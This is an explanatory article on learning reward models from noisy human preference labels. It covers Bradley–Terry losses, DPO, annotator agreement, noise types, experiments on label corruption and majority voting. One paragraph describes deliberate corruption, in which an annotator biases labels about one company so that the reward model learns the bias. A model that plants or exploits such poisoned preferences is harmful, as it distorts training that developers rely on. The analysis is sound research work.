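# Learning rewards from noisy human feedback: majority voting, uncertainty estimates and robust training

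## How human comparisons become a reward, and how the labels go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments about which output is better. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, as with the tone of a refusal or the quality of a story. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers train a reward model on many thousands of these labels so that it can give any response a numerical score. They then train the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, to produce responses that score well.

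Many labels are wrong, unstable or open to dispute. Annotators hurry, misread, and choose confident nonsense over a plain correct answer, and some pairs have no correct choice. Researchers have tried collecting several votes on each pair, giving more weight to reliable annotators, changing the training loss, searching for bad labels, and measuring how uncertain the reward model is. Each method relies on an assumption about how labels go wrong, and these assumptions are easier to judge after following a single label through training.

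### One comparison, from prompt to policy

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an ambiguous preference from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected from crowd workers. A user asks a chatbot for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The annotator picked the first.

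The label enters training through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true quality $r^*(x,y)$. The chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1^*}}{e^{r_1^*} + e^{r_2^*}} = \sigma\big(r_1^* - r_2^*\big),$$

where $r_1^*$ and $r_2^*$ are the true qualities of the two responses and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two qualities matters. Equal responses split the votes evenly, a gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of them, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

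Nobody observes $r^*$, so developers fit a neural network $r_\theta$ in its place, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project gathered labels faster by having each annotator rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled these heavily overlapping pairs together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

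A training step on one label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a weight proportional to $1 - \sigma(\text{margin})$. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the margins for each pair, and three of their examples show how much this weight varies. The running-routine pair has a margin of 0.0027, so its weight is about 0.5. In a second pair, the annotator preferred a refusal to give out a singer's home address over a response that supplied one; the margin is 9.16 and the weight roughly 0.0001. In the third, somebody asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the label favours "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice; the margin is −5.86 and the weight 0.997. The wrong label therefore gets twice the weight of the ambiguous one and nearly ten thousand times the weight of the clear one. The loss treats a correctly labelled pair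 that the model has yet to learn the same way as a pair whose label is backwards, because both have large negative margins.

The annotator's click then reaches the policy by way of the scores. The policy $\pi_\theta$ generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

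$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the policy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

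Best-of-N selection uses no reinforcement learning. It samples N responses, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the original model is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.2 for eight samples and only 5.2 for 512, so it is a mild form of optimisation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that for the reward gives

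$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can afford to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a log-ratio: write $h_\theta(y)$ for the logarithm of the policy's probability of producing $y$ divided by the reference model's. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

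$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

DPO's gradient uses the same weighting as before, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order from the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. DPO therefore depends on the weighting, even though it also gives reversed labels more influence on training.

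### How often annotators agree

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, which it describes as poor. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Anthropic had selected the workers for the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations also judge well, and had not filtered them by agreement. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and a further group, whom OpenAI hired without the usual screening test, did so 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

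Agreement in later datasets mostly stays near this range. For *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, every annotator had a degree and had correctly labelled at least nine of ten easy test pairs. Average agreement was still only 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% by type of task. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports 65.1% agreement between pairs of annotators comparing chatbot dialogues, excluding ties. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% on 300 samples, and treats 60–75% as normal.

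Some of the disagreement comes from the question annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Two annotators giving an overall preference may weigh helpfulness against safety differently without either making a mistake.

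How ties are counted also affects measured agreement. In the five-person human panel for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the pairs that annotators judged differently had one annotator calling a tie and the other picking a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that on MultiPref, a dataset with both crowd and expert labels, the two domain experts on an item disagree 50.1% of the time. If there were only two possible answers, random choices would produce about the same rate, so the count probably includes ties or degrees of preference.

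At the other extreme, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for Nvidia's dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, measured after filtering. Three to five people labelled each pair on a six-point scale. The team kept the three votes closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. This selection raises the measured agreement. With five votes and only two options, the closest three would always be unanimous, even if every annotator had guessed. The six-point scale weakens this effect, but the kappa still describes filtered data and is not comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%.

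People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and made the same choice in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated choices they had first called strong more often than slight ones (73.9% against 58.6%), though with so few repeats the difference could be due to chance. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that one annotator had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They doubt that such an answer reflects a preference at all.

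### From agreement to accuracy

It is tempting to read 72.6% agreement as 27.4% wrong labels. But when two annotators disagree, one of them is right, and sometimes they agree because both are wrong. If each is right with probability $a$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}\big).$$

Agreement of 72.6% then implies accuracy of about 84%, or a flip rate of 16%. (The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct one.)

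This calculation assumes that every pair has a correct answer, that all pairs are equally hard, that the annotators are equally accurate and do better than chance, and that one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the last condition, conditional independence given the true label, as the key assumption of the classic statistical model of crowdsourcing. Real annotation violates most of these conditions, some of them by a wide margin.

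Annotators' agreement can be a misleading guide to their accuracy when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose annotators are certain and correct on 45% of pairs and guess on the other 55%. Their agreement and accuracy are both about 72.6%, but if errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, that agreement rate would imply 84% accuracy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that difficulty does vary, with OpenAI's researchers agreeing with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed, which suggests that many disagreements were slips or oversights, although their judgments were no longer independent after the discussion.

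Shared errors cause a similar problem. Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred responses containing broken web links, since few of them checked. If a flaw like this fools every annotator on a tenth of the pairs, 72.6% agreement is compatible with 73% accuracy. Unequal skill slightly raises the average accuracy implied by the same agreement. A perfect annotator and one who is right 72.6% of the time also agree on 72.6% of pairs, but their average accuracy is 86%. In general, annotators with accuracies $a$ and $b$ have an agreement rate $A$ that satisfies $(2a-1)(2b-1) = 2A-1$. At Anthropic's 63% agreement, the crowd workers' accuracy would be 63% if the researchers never erred and about 76% if both groups erred equally often.

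The same caution applies to the range of 20–40% noisy labels that Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) compiled from published work in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Only one entry in their table, the 19–37% for crowd workers on the MT-Bench benchmark, concerns people. The rest describe AI judges and reward models. The range also treats every disagreement with a reference judgment as an error. If the reference is as fallible as the annotators, 19–37% disagreement corresponds to a flip rate of about 11–25%.

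Attempts to find the wrong labels directly give very different totals. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that detects probable label errors, on several public datasets. It flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF, 47.77% of SHP (another large human-labelled set) and 3.58% of HelpSteer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF's test split that picked out the 450 most anomalous of 8,552 pairs. An AI arbitrator confirmed 191 of them as errors (2.2% of the split), and models from three providers all agreed on only 38.

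The audit's 2.2% is a lower bound, because the audit started from a short list of suspect labels. The 39% is probably too high. Pan and colleagues assess each response on its own instead of in pairs, and a flagged response may still be better than the one it was compared with, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean that the annotator chose wrongly. For HH-RLHF, the evidence supports little more than a true flip rate somewhere between these figures.

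### Ways of being wrong

A flip rate says how many labels are wrong and nothing about which ones. Every defence against noise needs some assumption about which.

The simplest kind of label error is a random flip, where each label is reversed with the same probability ε regardless of the pair. The standard example is a slip of the mouse. Another is a worker who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs. This adds 10 percentage points of wrong labels, because half of the random clicks are correct.

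The flip rate can instead depend on whether the better response is the first or the second, or the longer or the shorter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an example involving length. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the versions. They chose the improved version 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter. If the edits were real improvements, people made mistakes more often when the better summary was the shorter one.

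With logistic noise, a label is more likely to be reversed when the two responses have closer scores. If $\Delta$ is the true gap in quality, the chance of a reversed label is $\sigma(-\Delta/\gamma)$, where a higher temperature $\gamma$ means a more erratic annotator. At $\gamma = 1$, a gap of 3 produces 5% reversals and a gap of 0.1 produces 48%. The running-routine pair is an example of this kind of noise. Gao and colleagues also simulate a similar kind, adding Gaussian noise to each response's score before the comparison, to represent an imperfect reward model acting as the labeller.

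The Bradley–Terry model assumes logistic noise. Given enough labels with this noise, the ordinary loss recovers the true scores, and a different temperature only rescales them. Random flips are a problem because they don't fit this assumption. At a margin of 9.16, the Bradley–Terry model predicts one reversed label in about 9,500. If the flip rate ε is 10%, one label in ten is reversed at any margin, and the reward model can fit those labels only by moving scores closer together than they should be.

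In instance-dependent noise, the error rate depends on the whole example. Pan and colleagues write it as $\rho(x)$, the probability that the observed judgment of example $x$ differs from the true one. Logistic noise is a special case in which the error rate depends only on the gap in quality. People can also choose wrongly when the gap is wide, as with the dead links or the fluent wrong answer that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists under "confidence bias". These errors cause trouble because a method designed for errors only among close pairs will treat the wrong labels as reliable.

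Annotators also differ in how they err, which is usually described with a confusion matrix for each person, giving the probability that they record one answer when another is true. On the OpenAI summarisation project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Unreliable annotators may also err more in one direction than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators of PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, at the median of inconsistency, and the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since somebody who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the gap is real, careless labels bias a dataset towards leniency, and collecting more of them will not remove the bias.

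Deliberate corruption differs from all of these because somebody chooses which labels to reverse, so a low average flip rate offers little protection. For example, an annotator might work honestly except when a response mentions a particular company, and then always prefer the flattering version. Perhaps only one label in two hundred is false, which barely changes the agreement statistics, but the reward model still learns the bias because the false labels on that subject are consistent.

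### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can be uncertain about a pair for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more labels would reduce it. For example, a reward model trained only on English small talk would have high epistemic uncertainty about a legal question in Welsh. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves, which remains however many people vote. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues use logistic noise to imitate aleatoric uncertainty in human choices, and Gaussian noise to imitate the epistemic uncertainty of a reward model that has learned people's preferences imperfectly.

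For the running-routine pair, the margins from Wang and colleagues' ten reward models average almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The small spread suggests low epistemic uncertainty, but the models predict that the next annotator is about equally likely to choose either response. A thousand more votes would let us estimate that probability more precisely, but would not make any single vote easier to predict.

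Neither definition covers mistakes that annotators share. If most of a crowd prefers the response with the dead link, a thousand more votes from that crowd will reduce uncertainty about the crowd's preference, and the reward model will score the wrong response higher with more confidence.

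## What wrong labels do when nothing is done about them

Random flips are the easiest errors to analyse, because every label has the same chance ε of coming out backwards. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would prefer response 1 to response 2 if nobody made slips. A recorded label favours response 1 if the annotator preferred it and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred response 2 and the label flipped. The share of recorded labels that favour response 1 is therefore

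$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

Subtracting one half from each side gives $q-\tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$. If ε is below one half, $q$ and $p$ are on the same side of one half, so a developer with enough labels on a pair can still tell which response people prefer. But wrong labels shrink that response's lead. At a flip rate of 25%, a response that 90% of people prefer wins only 70% of the recorded labels.

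The margin shrinks as well. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the margin that minimises the DPO loss on a single pair, which is the log-odds of the observed preference, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The reward-model loss has the same form and the same solution. For the pair with 90% support, the best margin falls from 2.20 to 0.85. Other pairs fare as follows at a flip rate of 25%:

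| True preference | Correct margin | Observed preference | Learned margin | Labels needed (clean labels = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 52.5% | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 62.5% | 0.51 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70.0% | 0.85 | 9.3 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 | 77 |

No pair can have an observed preference above 75%, so no learned margin can exceed 1.10. The widest margins shrink by the largest factor, so a developer can't correct the scores by multiplying them all by a constant.

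Uneven shrinkage can reverse a ranking. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true scores of 4.4, 4.3, 2.2 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. The ordinary loss puts A 1.07 above D but B 1.67 above D, because B's lead over D is the sum of the B–C and C–D margins, which are moderate and shrink less. B therefore ranks above A, and collecting more labels does not correct this. Comparing every pair equally often avoids the problem.

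### The price in labels

The last column of the table gives the number of noisy labels needed to estimate the true preference as precisely as one clean label. For close pairs, the variance of a single label, $q(1-q)$, is about a quarter with or without flips, but flips multiply the preferred option's lead by $(1-2\varepsilon)$. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the same relative precision takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels.

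A flip rate of 25% therefore requires four times as many labels. The 16% that InstructGPT's agreement figures imply would require 2.2 times as many. At 40% the multiple is 25, and at 45% it is 100. The 77 in the table matters less, because it takes few labels to see which response wins a 99% pair.

The same relation between the flip rate $\varepsilon$ and the number of labels appears in theory about whole models. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) bounds the estimation error of a loss that corrects for flips, and the main term grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies ordinary losses, including DPO's, over a limited number of training steps. It assumes that prompts form two clusters in the network's internal representation, each with its own correct answer.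 With tight clusters and $N$ labels, the error on new prompts stays near zero until the gap between the flip rate and one half shrinks to roughly $\sqrt{\log N / N}$ times a factor that grows as the clusters loosen. With loose clusters, the model needs far more labels to tolerate the same noise.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how much wrong labels damage a trained policy, using models from Google's older T5 family. They fine-tuned a model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, to give helpful replies in dialogue. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. A gold reward model, which had 11 billion parameters and was trained on human labels, scored the responses, and its scores defined the correct label for each pair.

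The researchers then corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels with random flips, logistic noise or Gaussian noise. They trained the policy on the resulting data with DPO and counted how often the gold model scored the trained policy's responses above those of the untrained version.

Up to a noise rate of 30%, each additional ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten points of noise lowered it by 20 to 30. At 45% the trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons, but at 50% it won fewer than half, so training on pure noise did harm. The win rate falls faster at high noise rates because the number of labels needed grows faster there. Going from clean labels to 30% noise multiplies that number by about six, and going from 40% to 45% multiplies it by four. The paper's abstract emphasizes the 30-point drop, which occurs at noise rates higher than most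 estimates for human annotators.

Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by strengthening the KL penalty (raising β) and by raising the dropout rate, the share of the network randomly switched off during training. The stronger penalty did not help and sometimes hurt, and more dropout made results clearly worse. Both changes limit how much the policy learns from any label, correct or incorrect, so there was little reason to expect them to favour the correct ones.

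Filtering worked better under favourable conditions. The researchers used the gold model's scores to compute a confidence for each pair and discarded pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed over half of the data, but the policy still improved consistently under logistic and Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data. Filtering had no effect under random flips, where the share of wrong labels stayed the same at every threshold.

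The last result reflects the fact that the filter removed close pairs regardless of their labels. Close pairs contain most of the errors under logistic and Gaussian noise, but random flips are no more common in close pairs than in others. A filter for labels that contradict the gold scores would have caught every random flip, but developers could not use one because they have no gold model. The same objection applies in part to the filter in this experiment. Practical filters must estimate confidence from the noisy labels.

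The general shape of the study's curve has held up, and changes in the loss and better filters have replaced regularisation. Later work has mostly complicated the study's conclusion that the type of noise makes no difference.

### Why accuracy misses the damage

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, which random label flips mostly don't change.

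Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance holds until 30–40% of labels are wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Because guessing scores 50%, a model that falls from 70% accuracy to 63% keeps nine-tenths of its accuracy but loses about a third of its lead over guessing. Predicted probabilities also drifted towards 0.5, as the flip formula implies. On one dataset this improved calibration, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

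A policy trained on scores with smaller margins moves less far towards better responses, because halving every score under the KL-penalised objective has the same effect as doubling β. Lowering β would compensate if all the margins shrank by the same factor, but in the table they shrink by different factors.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training labels. The average margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and 32.6% for Gemma, which has 2 billion. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, but by 17.4 at 50%.

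Model size may partly explain the difference between the two halving points, but two models are too few to establish that. If a model fits the observed preferences exactly, its margins should halve when 25% of labels are flipped, or earlier. Gemma's 32.6% is above that limit, probably because of incomplete training or the smooth curve that Wu fitted through five noise levels. The flips were also added to errors already in HH-RLHF, which Wu estimates at 10–15%.

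As the signal weakened, the models relied more on superficial features. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were flipped.

Wu then used the corrupted models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts. The original model's selections gained 0.335 in reward over a random pick, and this gain disappeared when 50% of the labels were flipped. Every corrupted model still gave its own selections higher scores as N grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. The gains were scored by the reward model trained on the original labels, so they measure agreement with that model more than quality as judged by people.

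In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N and real PPO training. They built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.75) and PPO results less well (0.61). Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

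Statistical tests can detect label corruption that doesn't show up in accuracy. In Wu's data, comparing five models trained on corrupted labels with five trained on clean ones revealed the corruption even when only 10% of the labels were flipped. But the comparison requires a model trained on clean labels, and a developer who had those labels would have used them for training in the first place.

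### Which labels are wrong

Wu began with an experiment in which 50 crowd workers each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After four of those choices, the page that asked for a written reason showed the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 people missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star and after the swap praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

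The 91% is not an error rate, because the experiment secretly switched people's answers after they clicked, which ordinary annotation tools don't do. Some participants also remembered more than they reported. In 34.5% of the swaps, the written reason fitted the response they had originally picked, while in 21% it fitted the substitute. Most of the remaining reasons were too vague to match to either. The experiment still suggests that people hold many of these preferences loosely, and the same participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

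If weak preferences are the ones that get mislabeled, errors should be concentrated in pairs with small margins. To test the effect, Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and, in a separate run, on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. With DeBERTa, the small-margin run changed the preferred response on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the large-margin run and 20% for random flips at the same rate.

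Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of noise did similar harm at equal rates. The two results are compatible because, under all three kinds, each label is still more likely to be right than wrong. Even the closest pairs get the right label slightly more than half of the time under logistic noise, so across many similar pairs most labels are correct. Im and Li's theorem gives nearly the same guarantee for random flips and for logistic noise. In Wu's targeted runs, however, every label in the chosen group is wrong, so the model learns the opposite order there, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce that error. Shared human errors, such as approving a dead link that nobody clicks, are closer to this case.

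So it matters where the errors fall, but it is much less certain that close pairs are the worst place for them. In a simple linear reward model, each pair influences the scores in proportion to the gap between its responses, at least at the start of training. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the widest 30% of pairs supply about 58% of the influence and the closest 30% supply about 7%. Reversing the labels on the wide pairs should therefore reverse the model's rankings, and reversing those on the close pairs should have little effect, which is the opposite of what Wu reports. The paper does not explain how it measured the margins used to sort the pairs, and they may not have tracked differences in quality.

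*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested labeling errors that depend on the pair being compared but don't reverse a whole group. Every existing method it compared lost accuracy sharply as the share of flipped labels rose, and ordinary DPO was among the most sensitive. Loss functions designed for noisy labels did moderately better.

### Flipping a label and replacing it

Claims that models tolerate huge amounts of noise often come from experiments that replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them. Replacing 50% of the labels in a two-way comparison flips only 25% of them, because half of the random labels are correct. Flipping 50% would leave no information. Replacement does even less harm when there are more options. In image classification with ten categories, replacing half of the labels leaves the correct category with 55% of them and each wrong category with 5%, so a classifier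 can easily learn the correct one.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested noise on seven-point labels, which run from "significantly worse" to "significantly better" with a tie in the middle. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a loss that learns the boundaries between the seven levels. In one test they moved labels up or down by one level. Even after they had moved every label, the model scored 0.846 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 0.843 with the original labels. This kind of noise is limited, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference but can't reverse it.

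In another test they replaced labels with random ones. Three of the seven levels favour each response, so replacing 25% of the labels that express a preference reverses about 11% of all such labels.

| Share replaced at random | Share reversed | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 |

Afsharrad and colleagues say performance at 25% matches the clean baseline. That holds on their other benchmark, RM-Bench (0.655 against 0.654), but on RewardBench the model lost four points. Differences of this size may partly be due to chance, since under one-level moves the score rose from 0.808 with 75% of labels moved to 0.846 with all of them moved.

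A large dataset can offset a good deal of noise if the noise is of the right kind. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained much smaller reward models on them. They then ran best-of-N selection and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. This peak grew with the number of labels $M$ in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each doubling of the data added a little less than the one before.

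When they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels, and the same pattern held with a slightly looser fit ($R^2$ of 0.951 instead of 0.992 for the smallest model). This is the easiest test of noise, because the ordinary loss assumes exactly Bradley–Terry noise. The text also gives no figure for how much the noise reduced the reward.

The scaling law does allow a rough estimate of the harm from random flips. If a 25% flip rate is equivalent to discarding three-quarters of the labels, a developer with 300,000 labels gets the results expected from 75,000. On the fitted curve, that loses about a fifth of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels. The estimate leaves out the uneven shrinkage of margins, which extra labels do not correct.

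## Majority voting over repeated labels

One way to recover some of that loss is to ask several people about each pair and keep the answer that most of them gave. Suppose an odd number $m$ of annotators judge a pair, each is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_m = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, a^k (1-a)^{m-k}.$$

If three annotators each label correctly with probability $a$, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability $a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$, because either all three are right or exactly one is wrong, which can happen in three ways. Condorcet showed in 1785 that as voters are added, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if each voter is right more than half the time, and 0 if each is wrong more than half the time.

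| Each annotator right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 69% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |

When annotators are right 75% of the time (a flip rate of 25%), a majority vote of three raises accuracy by about nine percentage points, and a vote of five adds another five or six. When they are right only 55% of the time, voting helps very little. It takes about 45 such annotators to match a single annotator at 75%, so better instructions would probably cost less than more labels.

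The 40% row describes pairs on which annotators share a bias, such as pairs with dead links that Anthropic's crowd workers rarely clicked. Each extra vote makes the wrong label more likely, and if the vote is unanimous, the wrong label appears to be among the most reliable in the dataset.

If a coin flip decides ties, adding one voter to an odd number of voters does not make the majority vote more accurate. Two voters do exactly as well as one, and four do exactly as well as three.

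The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard. If so, three votes would raise the 84% accuracy implied by InstructGPT's agreement figures to 93%. But the same figures also fit a case where annotators know the answer on 45% of pairs and guess on the rest, and then adding votes wouldn't improve accuracy. A developer can't distinguish the two cases with three votes per pair, since 59% of pairs would be unanimous in both. Five votes per pair are enough, because 41% of pairs would be unanimous in the first case and 49% in the second.

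### More votes or more pairs

For the price of three votes on one pair, a developer could pay for one vote on each of three pairs. If each vote has a 25% chance of being flipped at random, taking the majority of three cuts the flip rate of the final label to 15.6%. By the $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule, close pairs then need 2.1 times as many labels as clean data would, instead of 4.0 times. Each majority label is therefore worth about 1.9 single labels but takes three votes to produce.

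Majority voting becomes less worthwhile as annotators improve. At a flip rate of 10%, the majority of three labels is worth 1.4 single labels. At high flip rates, its value approaches but never exceeds 2.25 single labels. If new pairs cost nothing, a developer should therefore spend the budget on labeling them.

Preparing new pairs also costs money. A language model can write two responses for almost nothing, but a realistic prompt from a doctor may cost more than the judgment. At a 25% flip rate, three votes per pair are a better use of the budget than single votes on more pairs if preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as one judgment.

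Voting also reduces the uneven shrinkage of margins, which labeling new pairs does not. At a 25% flip rate, a majority vote over three labels raises the cap on learned margins from 1.10 to 1.69, and a vote over five raises it to 2.16.

Repeated labels are easiest to justify for test sets. If 25% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and a true difference of ten points between two models shows up as five. More test pairs would measure this five-point difference more precisely but would not bring it closer to ten. With a majority vote over five labels per pair, the perfect model scores 90% and the difference shows up as about eight points.

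Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested the trade-off on language tasks with a budget of 12,000 annotations. They simulated buying labels by drawing them from datasets that already had several per example. One training set had 12,000 examples with one label each, and another had 4,000 examples, each labeled by a majority vote of three annotations. They trained three models of very different sizes, although the smallest could not do the question-answering task. The scores below are averages over the models.

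| Task | 12,000 examples, one label | 4,000 examples, majority of three | Targeted relabelling | 12,000 examples, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Majority voting performed worse in all 11 combinations of model and task. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on the first two tasks and 4.5 on the last.

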